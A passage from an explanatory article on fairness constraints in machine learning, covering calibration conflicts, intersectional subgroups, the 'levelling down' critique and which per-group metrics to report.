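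This matters when people act on the score itself. Clinical guidelines often recommend treatment above a stated risk. If a reported risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 8% in one group and 12% in another, doctors who follow the guideline will treat the two groups at different levels of actual risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that models trained for equalized odds are unlikely to fit such guidelines.

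The conflict applies to scores but not to decisions. A hospital that is allowed to use A in its decisions can keep calibrated scores and set a separate cutoff for each group, so that it flags the same share of each group or misses the same share of each group's sick members. Petersen and colleagues therefore consider matching whole distributions stricter than either goal requires.

Matching within labels can also erase differences in severity. If sick patients in one group tend to reach hospital later, their disease will be more advanced on average. An encoder that gives sick patients in both groups the same distribution of Z then has to represent a severe case in one group like a milder case in the other. Petersen and colleagues conclude that hiding group membership may require a model to treat similar patients differently.

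### Gaps at intersections

Matching men with women, and older people with younger people, can still leave older women at a disadvantage. In this invented example, 100 people from each of four groups apply for a loan, and the table shows how many from each group the lender approves.

| | Men | Women | Total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Older | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total (of 200) | 100 | 100 | |

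The lender approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the younger applicants and half of the older ones. Demographic parity holds for sex and for age, but an older man is more than twice as likely to get a loan as an older woman.

A penalty on the four joint groups prevents this. If Z has the same distribution in all four groups, it has that distribution in any mixture of them, so its distribution is also the same for both sexes and for both age groups. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves a similar result for its own measure of fairness.

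The difficulty is sample size, since each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups. The Stanford data contain about 450 Black patients who returned to hospital within 30 days. Splitting them by sex and six age bands leaves an average of 38 in each group, even when the whole database is used. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) tests joint groups with a penalty on mutual information instead of the MMD. On Adult, it combines race, sex and relationship status into eight groups and reports less bias with a modest loss of accuracy. The method needs batches large enough to include every subgroup, which was hard to do with its celebrity photographs, where one subgroup of women was hundreds of times larger than another.

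The groups that show a gap may be the wrong ones to match, and more detailed groups aren't always better. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model had used as signs of disease. Once the test data were balanced for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

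Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. They made a misleading signal agree with the label for 95% of one group and 80% of the other, and trained 306 models using different definitions of the groups. The methods included CFAIR, which matches representations within each label. With some definitions, mitigation gave worse results than no mitigation. A developer who sees a gap between men and women should therefore look for its cause before penalising differences between the sexes.

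### The argument against levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can move the Black patients with the least certain predictions from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and the developers will accept only so many. If a gap remains, they can close it only by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

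Mittelstadt and colleagues think the cause is the usual way of choosing a model. Equal opportunity requires two groups to have the same detection rate, but that rate can be high or low. Developers then pick the most accurate model that meets the condition. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate solution raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, on Adult and German credit, and saw this pattern in both. They acknowledge that the pattern alone doesn't prove levelling down, because the losses might have been necessary.

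Their objection goes beyond lost accuracy. When Jackson, Mississippi had to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the closure showed that the city preferred having no public pools to having integrated ones.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group, such as detecting at least 80% of cancers. Lowering the better-off group's rate doesn't help meet this requirement. On Adult, they raised the share of women with a positive prediction to the men's level and left the men's share unchanged. This reduces accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity does. The approach suits cancer screening, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed case. It suits lending less well, because more approvals mean more people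 with loans they can't repay.

One reply to this argument is that equal allocation can itself be the aim. If a training programme has only 100 places, a loss for the better-off group is a gain for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that lowering one group's share can be justified for scarce goods, and Petersen and colleagues say that demographic parity may be a sensible goal when hospitals ration resources. Accuracy still matters in these cases, because a penalty that makes the scores noisier gives places to people who need them less. Some researchers go further and treat prediction errors as a burden that groups should share equally. That is hard to defend in diagnosis, where an extra error for one patient does not help anyone else.

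Another reply is that the loss of accuracy may not be real, because the labels may reflect past discrimination, as in the earlier example of mislabelled repayers. The X-ray labels were least accurate for the oldest patients, but matching the scores of older and younger patients would not correct those labels.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also discuss levelling down as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to any couples while the courts considered same-sex marriage. Developers could similarly degrade a model to stop a company from deploying it before it works for everyone. But this is a reason to delay deployment and doesn't justify giving patients a worse model.

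Another option is to replace the penalty with worst-group training, which minimises the highest error rate of any group. Making another group worse never improves this objective, so it does not reward levelling down. However, Zhang and colleagues found that worst-group methods did no better than using balanced data. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, GroupDRO, the best-known worst-group method, left both groups worse off on five of seven datasets, as many as GapReg did.

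Changing the training data worked better. Tan and colleagues found that random image augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each picture, harmed neither group on any of the seven datasets. In their figures, the gap in accuracy or AUC between the groups widened on five of the seven because the better-off group gained more, though they describe the result as a gain in fairness. For a diagnostic tool, a wider gap with no harm to either group is still better than a narrower gap with more errors in both, but it doesn't help a lender that has to equalise approval rates.

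### What to report for each group

Before adopting a penalised model, a developer should report these figures for every group, next to those for an unpenalised model and for one trained on balanced data:

- the number of people in the test set with each label;
- the approval rate, and the shares of people with Y = 1 and with Y = 0 whom the model approves, at the cutoff that the organisation will use;
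- the AUC, which shows whether the model ranks people less well or has only shifted their scores;
- the average score minus the base rate, with a plot of observed outcomes against predicted risk;
- the change in each figure from the unpenalised model, with a confidence interval.

Reporting approval rates alone isn't enough, because matching them across groups on the Adult dataset doubled the equal opportunity gap. Results tables should also have separate rows for joint groups, such as older women, wherever the numbers allow. With 45 positive cases and a detection rate of 80%, the standard error is six percentage points, so a serious drop in a group's detection rate could easily go unnoticed.

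The developer should also decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable in any group. If a value of λ makes accuracy worse in every group, using it can be justified only if equal rates matter in themselves or there is evidence that the labels are wrong.
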